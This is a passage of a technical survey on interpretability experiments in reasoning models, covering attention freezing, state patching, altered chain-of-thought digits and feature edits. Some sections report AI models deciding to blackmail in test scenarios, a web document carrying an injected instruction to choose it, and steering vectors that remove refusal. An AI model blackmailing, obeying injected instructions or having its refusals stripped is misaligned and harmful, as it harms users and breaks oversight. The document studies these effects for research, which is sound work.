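Kang and colleagues also looked for the signal that marks a conflict. They took a vector that other researchers had found makes reasoning models backtrack, interpreted it as "doubt", and subtracted it from the altered number's residual stream at layer 12. The model then followed the altered digit 56.6% of the time. Adding the vector lowered the rate, and random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between altered and unaltered states was small and nearly at right angles to the doubt vector, and subtracting an enlarged version of that difference raised the rate only to 30.9%. They call these results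 inconclusive. The doubt vector may change how readily the model follows any number without being the signal that normally marks a conflict.

### Error detection or a failed match

Some of the evidence that the model detects the error comes from its own text. Kang and colleagues let it continue freely after an alteration and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them (matching the earlier figure by coincidence), often with "Wait". In another 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong final answer. In the rest, it reached the correct answer without first acknowledging the error, either by inserting an unnecessary step that cancelled the error or by switching to the correct sum. The 60 continuations come from only five addition problems, but a language model that labelled all 3,072 continuations also classed about two thirds as corrections.

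Other reasoning models recover from errors too. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models at five points in their own correct reasoning and made seven kinds of change, including wrong steps, invented facts and random characters. Most models still solved nearly all the problems, though irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the remaining reasoning. Paraphrasing the chain introduced no errors but made expressions of doubt rarer and lowered accuracy, so the researchers regard doubt as central to recovery. They also cite a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, in which gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of Kang and colleagues' model, succeeded 90.7% of the time on multistep arithmetic.

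These results make it plausible that gpt-oss-20b can recognize a wrong number. But the models had many tokens to find the errors, whereas Kang and colleagues' account requires the model to detect them within the first few layers of a single forward pass. *The Validation Gap* (2025) is more relevant. It describes "consistency heads" in the lower to middle layers of models that check arithmetic solutions. These heads attend strongly when the digits of a calculated result match those of the stated answer, and a small group of them can significantly affect whether the model detects an error.

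Matching digits is much simpler than checking a sum, and it may be enough to explain the shift in attention. Kang and colleagues altered different parts of the text, with attention free, and counted how often the next result followed the alteration:

| Altered part of "204 + 443 = 204 + 400 + 40 + 3 = 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 =" | Result followed the alteration |
|---|---|
| First 604 | 9.4% |
| Second 604 | 21.1% |
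| Both copies of 604 | 100% |
| Both copies of "204 + 400" and the first 604 | 19.5% |

When both copies are 704, the text contains the false statement "204 + 400 = 704", but the model followed it every time, so a wrong sum was not enough to make the model reject the number. The rejection depended on the two copies being different. A head might normally find the number it needs partly because the same number appears just before it. If the copies differ, the head loses this cue and its attention moves, even if no part of the network has detected an error. The transplant experiment fits this explanation as well as it fits error detection.

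The rates in the table's second and fourth rows add up to 40.6%. They would add up to 100% if the model always relied on either the second 604 or the steps before it. In most of the remaining cases, it probably kept the original result. The two conflicting numbers alone do not indicate which one is original, so the model must have used something else. Kang and colleagues suggest that it worked out the intermediate result from the two numbers in the question.

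The final answer behaved similarly. The chain states the finished sum twice before the model answers the user. Altering only the second statement never changed the final answer, while altering both changed it 99.2% of the time.

### How far the digit experiment generalizes

Kang and colleagues report the transplant experiment mainly for one step, but the results varied by step. Patterns from unaltered runs generally made the model more likely to follow the altered digit. But when the model only had to restate the finished sum, patterns from either kind of run made it less likely to follow the altered digit than when it computed its own attention. At the first addition, patterns from altered runs often led the model to write numbers that were neither the original nor the altered result.

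The researchers suggest that borrowed patterns damage the model because the attention weights no longer fit the content that the heads copy. They think the original answer tends to survive this damage because more mechanisms support it than support the altered one. If they are right, borrowed patterns may also distort the 73.3% figure, which could be too high or too low. A useful check would be to impose the same patterns on unaltered text and count how often the model still adds correctly.

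Their reason for borrowing patterns is sound. If they had imposed each problem's own unaltered pattern, they would have had no equivalent control, and a change in the answer might have come from the transplant confusing the model. They averaged over 20 patterns because they found that the model seemed to use different heads for similar work on different problems.

In a harder problem, the model might have no independent way to reach an intermediate result. Kang and colleagues expect some of the same behaviour there, because each step of a hard problem can be easy, but they have not tested this. With other instructions, and in a smaller DeepSeek model, the next number depended on the altered one either almost always or almost never. They did find a similar pattern across layers when gpt-oss-20b received no special instructions.

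Even within a single problem, the model often relied on the step only partly. Kang and colleagues found that it often assigned substantial token probability to both the original and the altered result. The shift in attention is therefore better understood as changing the balance between two computations than as switching one off.

### Edits that the model would not have written

The altered digit illustrates a wider problem with editing a chain of thought. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They compared the two in scenarios where a model may decide to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They inserted sentences that might discourage either action, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

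The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's reasoning, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model continue its own reasoning many times and selected continuations with the desired meaning. Off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the model went through with the action, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

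Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to error correction, in which the model ignores or soon overwrites a sentence that does not fit. Their analysis of the text around each insertion supports overwriting. In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan 62% to 65% of the time, almost as often as on-policy ones (67%). If the plan changed but the decision usually didn't, later reasoning must often have undone the change. But the on-policy sentences may have been more effective partly because they referred more specifically to the situation. The researchers did not examine attention, so their results don't show whether the model corrects itself through its attention weights or through the text it writes.

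A wrong digit after a correct one is clearly off-policy, since the model would almost never write 704 immediately after 604. The 21.1% rate may therefore underestimate how much the model relies on this number in normal reasoning. Resampling helps little here because hardly any natural continuations contain the wrong number. Imposing attention patterns from unaltered runs is another way to limit the model's reaction to an unnatural edit, but it introduces unnatural attention weights.

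### Choosing between answers that are already in the prompt

Kang and colleagues changed the content and controlled the attention weights. In their study of persuasion, Sun and colleagues also did the reverse, restoring only the attention weights of what they call decision heads, the heads that copy an answer option. The large effect in Llama 3 also appears in three other model families and in a second task, in which the model chooses the best of four web documents and one document contains an added instruction to choose it.

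| Model | Gain from restoring attention, factual questions | Gain from restoring attention, web documents | Chose the targeted option after a feature edit, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 points | 31.9 points | 55.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.9 points | 22.9 points | 75.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 points | 21.3 points | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 19.9 and 28.2 points (two heads) | 13.4 and 10.5 points | 89.5% (both heads) |

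The gains are increases in the probability of the answer that the model had given before the persuasion.

The last column tests what controls the heads' attention. A decision head's score for each token normally depends on many dimensions of the query and key states. Sun and colleagues looked for a single direction on each side that best reproduces these scores. If $r_q$ is the state at the answer position and $r_j$ the state at token $j$, the approximation is

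$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_q)\; c\; (u_k \cdot r_j),$$

where $u_q$ and $u_k$ are the two directions and $c$ is a positive constant, setting aside the effect of position. The first factor is the same for every option and was positive in every prompt they tested. It affects how sharply the head concentrates its attention but not which option comes first. That depends only on $u_k \cdot r_j$, the amount of one feature in each option's residual state.

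To test this feature, the researchers removed it from all of the head's keys and then added a large amount of it to the key of one option. They targeted each of the four options in turn, so if the edit had no effect, the model would choose the targeted option 25% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 56% to 90%. The rate stayed at 25% when they used random directions instead, and when they added the feature to the values while holding the attention weights fixed.

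The added amount was eight times the feature's normal standard deviation, so these rates show what the feature can do, not how strongly it acts in ordinary prompts. The null result for the values applies only to this direction, and the values matter in general because the head copies the option's identity from them.

Sun and colleagues then connected the feature to the persuasive passage. They replaced the wrong option's name in the passage with a phrase such as "a person" or "a country" and kept versions with which the model answered correctly. Next they took the output of an earlier attention layer at the option tokens in the original persuasive run and inserted it into the run without the name. This made the correct answer less likely. They used two tests to find out whether the effect ran through the decision heads' attention weights:

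- In the replay test, they recorded the weights that resulted from the insertion and imposed them on a fresh run without it. The weights alone reproduced much of the effect.
- In the freezing test, they made the insertion but held the weights at their previous values. This suppressed much of the effect.

Both tests also worked in the opposite direction, when the researchers inserted output from the run without the name into the persuasive run. Together, the results show that the weights were both sufficient and necessary for much of the effect. Sun and colleagues plot the results across layers and describe the share of the effect running through the decision heads as "substantial", without giving a single percentage. Including a few neighbouring heads generally increased that share.

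The earlier part of the route is less complete in some models. The researchers also transferred the outputs of eight influential earlier heads at the option tokens. In Llama 3, transferring the persuasive outputs closed 72% of the gap in the probability of the correct answer, and transferring in the opposite direction closed 46%. In Gemma 3, the figures were 12% and 63%.

These experiments test answer selection, not multi-step reasoning. The right and wrong options are both in the prompt, so redirecting attention from one to the other can be almost enough to determine the model's answer. When a model adds numbers, other computation still has to produce the sum. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism operates when a model writes freely.

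### Swapping states with attention frozen

In other experiments, freezing the attention weights makes little difference. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used pairs of short texts that lead to different next words, such as a positive and a negative film review. They copied the residual state at one position and layer from one text into the other and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other answer. They then repeated this with every attention weight from that point onwards held at its original value. Across 18,221 combinations of task, position and layer in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, freezing the weights preserved 90% of the summed effect.

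This result means that most of the effect did not depend on changes in the attention weights. Attention may still have contributed more than 10%, because heads with frozen weights still copy the altered state to other positions in the same proportions as before. The total also includes states at the last word, which can affect the prediction without passing through another position.

The result was different when Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped only one direction of the state, which they had trained to produce the other text's answer. At most locations, this changed the output more than swapping the whole state did, and freezing attention removed 58% of the extra change. Against a stricter baseline, which allows the whole state to act together with the state at another position, freezing attention removed 47% to 56% of the extra change, depending on the model.

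In one example, the model read the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and had to complete a conclusion about the film. Swapping the whole state at "cherished" after layer 10 shifted the model's preference 9% as much as swapping the entire review did. Swapping the learned direction shifted it 86% as much, but freezing attention reduced that to 9%.

It may seem impossible for part of a state to have more effect than the whole, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the states from the two reviews differ by $\Delta = (2, 0)$, and a head's score for this token changes by $a \cdot \Delta$ with $a = (0, 4)$. Swapping the whole state changes the score by zero, because the head does not read the first coordinate. Now take the direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping the state along $d$ adds

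$$(d \cdot \Delta)\,d = (1, 1),$$

which raises the score by 4. If the head gave this token 2% of its attention before, it now gives it about 53%. The edit has moved the state along the second coordinate, in which the two reviews do not differ at all. Swapping the whole state would cancel this movement.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a general version of this result for the first layer that reads the altered state. At 4,300 locations, swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, but swapping only the learned direction did. Freezing attention removed 75% of the summed effect at those locations. A large change in attention after such an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model redirects its attention this way on its own. Their tasks were short, and none of the models had been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length.

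### Steering a model to refuse or comply

Tanyel and Ayvaz cite another case in which attention weights play a minor part. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The vector in this study represents refusal. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

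Cheng and colleagues tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Before each new token, they ran the model without steering and recorded its attention weights. They then ran it with steering but used the recorded weights in every layer. On average, steering became only 8.83% less effective. When they instead kept the value vectors from the unsteered run, it became 64% less effective. Most of the steering vector's influence on attention heads therefore came from changing what the heads copied.

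The effect varied between models. Freezing the weights reduced compliance with harmful requests from 80% to 74% in Gemma 2, from 85% to 70% in Llama 3.2 and from 83% to 70% in Qwen 3. The procedure may underestimate the role of attention over a whole answer, because the weights are recorded from an unsteered run that processes the text the steered model has written so far. Once that text begins to comply, the recorded weights already reflect it, so freezing removes only the vector's immediate effect on attention. Cheng and colleagues studied one behaviour and added the vector at one layer in each model.

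The way they applied the vector helps explain the small effect. They added it at every token position. Setting aside rescaling and the rotation for position, this shifts every key in the next attention block by the same vector $k_s$. With $q'$ for the steered query, the new score for token $j$ is

$$q' \cdot (k_j + k_s) = q' \cdot k_j + q' \cdot k_s.$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. The shift in the keys therefore has no effect on the attention weights, and only the change in the query can alter them.

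Steering can work mainly through attention if researchers apply it to the queries. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examines this kind of steering, which changes the attention weights only if it shifts some tokens' scores more than others. Stronger steering more often moved attention away from a small set of tokens that the model needed for other tasks. Keeping the attention weights approximately constant largely suppressed the steering's effect. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite, but the difference is expected. Changing a query leaves the values in that layer untouched, so it can act only through the attention weights.

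### Why these results are compatible

For a single head, the effect of any intervention splits into two parts. Let $a_j$ and $v_j$ be the attention weight and value for token $j$ before the intervention, and $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ the same quantities afterwards. Leaving out the output matrix, the head's output changes by

$$\sum_j a'_j v'_j - \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j a_j (v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, v'_j.$$

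The first sum is the effect of new content under the old attention weights, and it remains when researchers freeze attention. The second is the effect of redirecting attention, which freezing removes. The architecture doesn't fix their relative size, and they can have opposite signs.

In refusal steering and in most swaps of whole states, the second sum contributes little to the final effect. In the persuasion experiments, it accounts for most of the decision heads' contribution, because the persuasive passage changes which option they copy much more than it changes the contents of each option's values. In the altered addition, both sums are large, but the new digit pushes the answer towards 744 and the shift in attention pushes it towards 644. Freezing attention therefore strengthens the effect of the altered digit but weakens the effects of persuasion, steering and learned directions.

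The share of an effect that runs through attention weights therefore depends on the intervention and the task, so it doesn't measure how much a model's reasoning depends on attention in general. The share should be large when an intervention creates or resolves a conflict between sources, and small when the sources agree. Kang and colleagues' test is consistent with this: when they altered both copies of the number so that the copies agreed, the model used the new number every time, although its attention was free to change.

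## Replacing whole residual states between runs

State patching inserts a residual state from a donor run into another run. It can detect a result that an MLP computed at a single position, which attention tests can miss. But a successful patch doesn't show which feature of the state mattered, or whether the patch changed what heads copied or where they attended.

The position and layer of a patch determine how informative its success is. A patch at the answer position near the end of the network is certain to succeed, so its success is less informative than success at an earlier position, where a patch can fail.

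### The bottleneck at the answer position

The model predicts the answer from the final residual state at the answer position alone, so everything that contributes to the answer has to pass through this vector. If researchers replace it with the corresponding vector from a donor run, the model makes the donor run's prediction, whatever mechanism produced that prediction.

In earlier layers, the outcome also depends on the rest of the text. Let $x_n^{l}$ be the state at the answer position $n$ after layer $l$, and let $C$ stand for the states at earlier positions that the remaining layers can read. In a model with $L$ layers, the final state is

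$$x_n^{L} = F_l(x_n^{l},\, C),$$

where $F_l$ represents all layers after $l$. A patch replaces $x_n^{l}$ with the donor's state but leaves $C$ unchanged. After the last layer, no layers remain and the donor's state goes straight to the unembedding matrix. After an early layer, the remaining layers can rebuild the original answer from $C$.

Suppose the model is completing "604 + 40 =" and the donor run contains "704 + 40 =". After the first layer, both states at the equals sign encode little more than an equals sign. Swapping them has almost no effect, because later heads still read 604 and the model still writes 644. If researchers swap the states after the last layer, the model writes 744. The layers in which the outcome changes show where in the network the answer position has collected the information for the answer, but not which heads collected it.

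Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, located this change in Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model with 40 layers. The model read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes, such as N18.9, from a list of 5,651 in the prompt. The first letter of a code indicates a broad clinical area, and the model writes that letter as a single token. For each of 746 code mentions, Saha Roy took a donor state from another mention in the same text, one where the model had chosen a different first letter.

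Swapping the state at the position where the model predicts the letter had no effect before layer 16. From layer 24 onward, the swap transferred the donor's choice. The log odds of the original letter fell by a median of 9.1 at layer 24, which divides the odds by about 9,000, and by 16.7 at layer 28.

Attention had moved the choice to this position in between. Of the 40 heads that mattered most for the letter, none were in the first 12 layers, two were in the next 12, and 24 were in the eight layers after that. Some of these heads read the lines of the code list that begin with the chosen letter. When Saha Roy blocked one such head in layer 28 from attending to those lines, the head lost a median of 70% of its effect on the decision. A similar head in layer 26 lost 33%. Blocking the same number of tokens in lines for other letters had no effect.

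A separate check in the same study shows why the bottleneck guarantees some results. Saha Roy ran the model on a different patient's summary, supplied the original run's current token, and inserted the original outputs of all 1,600 attention heads at that position. Because the embedding and attention outputs matched the original run, every MLP had to receive its original input. The original preference returned exactly, with a median difference of 0.000. This confirms that the intervention works as intended, but the preference would have returned however the model selected its codes.

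Inserting only a few heads' outputs is informative because the architecture does not guarantee that it will restore the original choice of letter. The eight highest-ranked heads restored 67% of that choice, and the top 40 restored 86%, compared with 4% for 40 random heads. These results don't explain how the model chooses correctly, because its codes agreed poorly with the reference codes, scoring 0.17 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

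### Written results that feed the answer

A patch at an earlier position can affect the answer only if attention carries the change forward. *From Reasoning to Answer* reports such patches in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used pairs of questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. Each model wrote out its reasoning and answer for both questions. The researchers then made the two texts the same length and ended the reasoning in each with a standard phrase stating the result, so they could exchange states at matching tokens.

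They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the recipient's original prediction and 1 means the donor's. Patching the number in the closing phrase raised the score to at most about 0.5. The researchers describe this as highly effective in flipping the answer, but that may be too strong. If each unaltered run favors its own answer by about the same margin, a score of 0.5 means the patched model gives the two answers equal probability, which is the problem with baselines that Nanda warns about. One would expect a partial effect here, since the recipient's question and the rest of its reasoning still supported the original answer.

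The pattern across layers is more informative than the size of the effect. Patching the number in the reasoning had less effect in later layers, while patching the last tokens before the final answer began to have an effect at a similar depth. This suggests that attention moved the number to the answer position in the middle layers, roughly where the same researchers had found the heads that attend most to the reasoning. The pattern also fits Kang and colleagues' layer sweep, in which replacing a number's state in the last few layers mostly left the sum unchanged.

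The effect was stronger when the closing phrase contained the same "boxed{" marker that precedes the final answer. The researchers suggest that attention heads that continue repeated sequences may have helped copy the number. With or without the marker, the patched token already stated the conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that the final answer depends on a written conclusion, but not that this conclusion depends on the reasoning before it.

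Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, examined the reasoning steps to find when an arithmetic answer becomes fixed. They gave nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Examples in the prompt showed the models how to copy out the equations, write the value of B ("B = 5"), and substitute it into the equation for A ("A = 1 + 5, A = 6").

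The researchers first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each variable's value from the residual state at each position and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for A was right at most 17.9% of the time before the model began its chain of thought, and at least 97% of the time during it. For the intermediate value B, the best accuracy was 50.5% before the chain and 100% during it. The model had apparently not worked out the final answer while reading the problem, although it may have had partial information about B.

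Kudo and colleagues then patched states in Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems. They divided the states into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers. They replaced all the states in a block with those from a run on a different problem, but kept the written text the same. They then counted how often the next number matched the one from the other run.

Patches changed the model's output when they covered the equation the model was completing or the most recent equation that supplied its inputs. For example, replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the chain changed the number after "B =", and replacing those at "B = 5" changed the number the model inserted into "A = 1 + 5". But replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the original problem had almost no effect on either number. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model computes its answers during the chain and that the chain faithfully reflects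 this computation.

The patches are good evidence that the model uses recently written values, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use the problem statement, because the chain repeats each equation before solving it. When the researchers patched the original "B = 2 + 3", the copy in the chain remained intact, and the model could calculate B from that. The model may still have needed the original equation to write the copy, even if it no longer needed it to calculate B. Kudo and colleagues explicitly leave open how the states at the problem shape the chain. In several models outside the Qwen family, patching the problem weakly affected B.

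Their success measure also misses partial effects, because an output counts as a success only if it is the donor's exact number. Suppose the original calculation is 2 + 4 and the donor's is 1 + 6. A patch that transfers only the 6 could make the model write 8. That would show that the state affects the answer, but it would count as a failure because the donor's answer is 7. This matters most for the final answer, because no single equation in the problem contains all the numbers needed to calculate it.

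### Does a state contain the solution or start one?

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) patched states between two runs on the same question, whereas the patches described so far used runs on different questions. In the donor run, the model wrote a chain of thought. In the recipient run, it was told to give only the final number. On the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% with a chain of thought and 8.7% when answering directly. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% with a chain of thought and 19.8% when answering directly.

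For each token in the chain of thought, the researchers took the residual state after every second layer and after the last layer. They inserted one state at a time at the end of the direct-answer prompt, after the same layer, and let the model continue freely. At least one inserted state led to the correct answer for 99.5% of problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including most of the problems that the original chain of thought had answered incorrectly.

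These percentages are less impressive than they look, because each problem allowed a very large number of attempts. In a sample of 100 problems, about 65,000 patches succeeded in Llama, or 650 per problem. The average success rate was between 20% and 31%, depending on the part of the network, so the researchers must have tried more than 2,000 patches per problem. A better measure is the share of patches that succeed, and what the model writes after them:

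| Llama's output after the patch | Correct | Share of outputs, first quarter of the chain | Share of outputs, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5% | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| One short step | 36.6% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| Only a final number | 10.8% | 32.9% | 48.6% |

When Llama gave a number straight away, it was right 10.8% of the time, only slightly above the 8.7% it got without a patch. Most successes came from outputs in which the model went on to write equations or reasoning. The question was still in the prompt, so the model could solve it itself. In these cases, the inserted state may only have made the model ignore the instruction to answer directly, without containing the solution.

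The results for the last layer support this explanation. Later tokens can attend to an earlier position only through keys and values that the network computes before the end of its last layer. A state inserted after that layer can therefore affect only the choice of the next token, which here is the first token of the output, and the model then generates the rest. Yet this layer was the most successful in Qwen, where 35.3% of patches led to the correct answer.

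For example, in its original chain, Llama calculated a profit of \$120,000 from renovating and selling a house. After a patch in the last layer, its output began with "increases the value of the house", and it then calculated the correct profit of \$70,000.

This could also explain why the type of token mattered. Patching in states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time in Llama, compared with 13.2% for numbers used in a calculation. Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that verbs and nouns encode richer information about the solution. But a verb naturally starts a sentence of reasoning, whereas a number looks like the final answer the prompt requested. When the patched state came from a number, 69% to 81% of outputs were just a final answer, depending on the kind of number.

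There is also reason to doubt that the solution was hidden in failed chains. In one problem, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the question is how long 720 grams will last. Llama's chain counted only one cat and gave six days. When a state from the 13th token, before any calculation, was inserted, the model wrote a new solution that counted all three cats and correctly gave two days. The model may simply have made a second attempt and avoided the mistake.

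The researchers tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect by replacing donor states that had worked with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% of these patches led to the correct answer, so the direction of the state mattered. But the test does not distinguish a state that carries information about this problem from one that just makes the model more likely to write out its reasoning. Inserting a state from the chain of thought for a different problem would help tell the two apart.

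Some late states probably did carry the answer. Among outputs that consisted only of a number, the success rate was 15.3% for states from the last quarter of the chain and about 9% for earlier ones. States from the last quarter also solved the most problems when the researchers counted only answers that appeared within 25 tokens. But no single combination of position and layer worked reliably, and the researchers had to combine the successes from at least 50 combinations.

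### Following information across several positions

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, combined state patching with attention masking, which made it possible to follow two pieces of information separately. They studied a small transformer with three layers that reasons without writing text. Between a start marker and an end marker, it produces six vectors in sequence, called latent steps, and then gives its answer. The task was to calculate

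$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. With the inputs 3, 4 and 5, for example, the intermediate result $s_2$ is 13. The next calculation gives 66, so the answer $s_3$ is 16.

To find out where the model kept $s_2$, the researchers changed $x_2$ so that the model would answer incorrectly, then restored individual states from the original run. Restoring the state at the start marker after the second layer brought back the correct answer every time. Restoring the first latent step did so in about 80% of cases, and the second in about 70% when they patched earlier layers. Restoring later steps had no effect.

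Liang and Pan also exchanged states between problems with the same $x_3$ but different values of $s_2$. In a separate test, they stopped the answer position from attending to any of the latent steps or markers except one. It could still attend to the original inputs.

| Position | Model gave the donor's answer after a swap | Accuracy when the answer position could read only this step or marker |
|---|---|---|
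| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

The two columns differ because one measures how swapping a state changes the answer, while the other measures how well the model can answer from that state alone. Swapping the state at the start marker had the largest effect, but the answer position could hardly use the marker directly, so the marker's information must first have passed to the latent steps. Swapping step 5 almost never produced the donor's answer, yet that step alone supported 47% accuracy, so it held a usable trace of $s_2$. The swap had little effect because the answer position in the intact model could also read the earlier steps, which still contained the original value. An early swap has more effect because the model computes the later steps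 from the altered state.

The last input, $x_3$, took a different route. After the researchers changed it, restoring latent steps never recovered the correct answer, but restoring the answer position after the second of the three layers always did. Because of the bottleneck, the second result alone is weak evidence about the route. But several heads at the answer position attended strongly to $x_3$, and probes could not read $x_3$ from the latent steps. Most likely, attention copied $x_3$ directly to the answer position, where the model combined it with $s_2$. Masking that connection would test this more directly.

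Even in this small model, explaining the answer requires both the latent states and the attention weights. The latent states supply $s_2$, and attention has to deliver both $s_2$ and $x_3$ to the position that combines them. This arrangement is specific to short problems. When the task had four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable in the latent steps.

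Larger models can have an answer available at an earlier position and still work it out again later. In the study of diagnosis codes, Saha Roy interrupted the model's reasoning early and added the phrase "So the code here is". In 36% of cases, the model already gave the right first letter when interrupted at some point after the previous code, a median of seven tokens before it would normally have written it.

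To find out whether this early information determined the eventual code, Saha Roy swapped the states of the eight tokens leading up to that point. Swapping them after layer 4 lowered the log odds of the original letter by 11.1 when the model had to answer immediately, but by only 3.8 when the original text continued to the code. In layers 12 to 20, the effect on the eventual code was about a quarter of the effect on the immediate answer. The model had evidently used attention to recover much of the information from the rest of the text. So a state can be enough to produce an immediate answer without determining the model's eventual answer.

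### Moving a computation into another prompt

When a patch changes a sum from 644 to 744, the inserted state may contain 704, 744 or some mixture of other information, so the change doesn't show that the state represents addition. A stricter test is to move a state from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another, and check whether the model performs the first prompt's operation on the second prompt's numbers.

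Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran such a test on the outputs of attention heads, which are only part of what enters the residual stream. The study used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and times. Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged one kind of task more than the others, then checked whether the task could be read from their outputs and whether restoring those outputs in the same prompt repaired the damage.

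In Qwen, one head passed these tests for adding and subtracting times. It belonged to a group of five heads whose removal lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring this head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% when its output was restored at the answer's tokens.

Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where the donor and recipient prompts asked for the same operation, the rise was 1.338. The patch therefore made the donor's answer more likely without specifically transferring addition, so the first result is not evidence that the head carries the instruction to add. The head's output reflected the general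 content of the prompt, which is not surprising because the head is in the first layer, where it can read only token embeddings.

None of the heads that Quirke tested cleanly transferred a computation. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and most of these results lack complete statistical intervals. In one follow-up, Quirke took a direction that distinguished addition from subtraction and added it to Qwen's residual stream during two-part calculations, but this also failed to change the operation. The corresponding test in Llama did not meet the study's conditions for a valid result.

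A negative result like this could also mean that the method is not sensitive enough. Quirke checked this in two ways. First, the method detected function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task and can use to make a model perform it in a new prompt. But the prompts in this test did not specify a competing task. Second, Quirke trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract single digits. In one version, the method found a compact residual state that could override the requested operation.

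Neither check shows that the method would detect what attention heads carry in a large model when the prompt asks for a different operation. Quirke therefore does not conclude that transferable representations of a computation are absent. They could exist in components the study did not test, or be spread across so many heads and positions that moving the output of a few heads would not be enough.

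## Editing single features in the residual stream

Unlike patching the whole residual state, editing a single direction in it can show which piece of information changes an answer. For example, if replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes a model's answer to a question about a spider's legs from 8 to 6, the model was probably using the animal's identity. Such edits often work in large models when the intermediate result is a word or a fact, but they have worked much less well for numbers. Some edits also change an answer through a route that the model does not normally use.

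### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method is a difference of means. Researchers average the residual states from texts that involve a concept and subtract the average from texts that do not. This cancels out whatever the two sets have in common, but the difference also includes anything else that separates them, such as subject matter or style.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each residual state from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

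$$x \approx \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction and $z_i$ is the amount of it in the state $x$. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts beforehand, but they do have to work out afterwards what each direction represents. They can also train a direction so that swapping it produces a chosen answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effects of directions trained this way were inflated.

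*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced another method, the Jacobian lens, which gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. It rests on how a small change in a residual state would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how fast each entry of one vector changes when each entry of another changes. With $x_t^{l}$ for the state at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $L$ for the last layer, the lens uses the average

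$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right].$$

The average runs over all positions $t$, all positions $t' \ge t$, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Averaging isolates the model's general tendency to say a word, which a Jacobian from a single text would mix with how that text uses the concept. Multiplying $J_l$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives $W_U J_l$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The row for "spider" is the direction in layer $l$ that, on average, most increases the logit of "spider" at the same position or a later one.

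To read a state with the Jacobian lens, researchers multiply the state by $J_l$, then apply the model's usual final rescaling, unembedding matrix and softmax to get a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_l$. The two methods agree in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives meaningful words in earlier layers.

In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, these words become meaningful about 38% of the way through the network and turn into next-token predictions after about 92%. In between, about 25 lens directions are typically active at a position, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the residual states. The paper calls this part of the states the J-space and compares it to the "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes selected information available to many specialized processes.

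### Swapping two concepts

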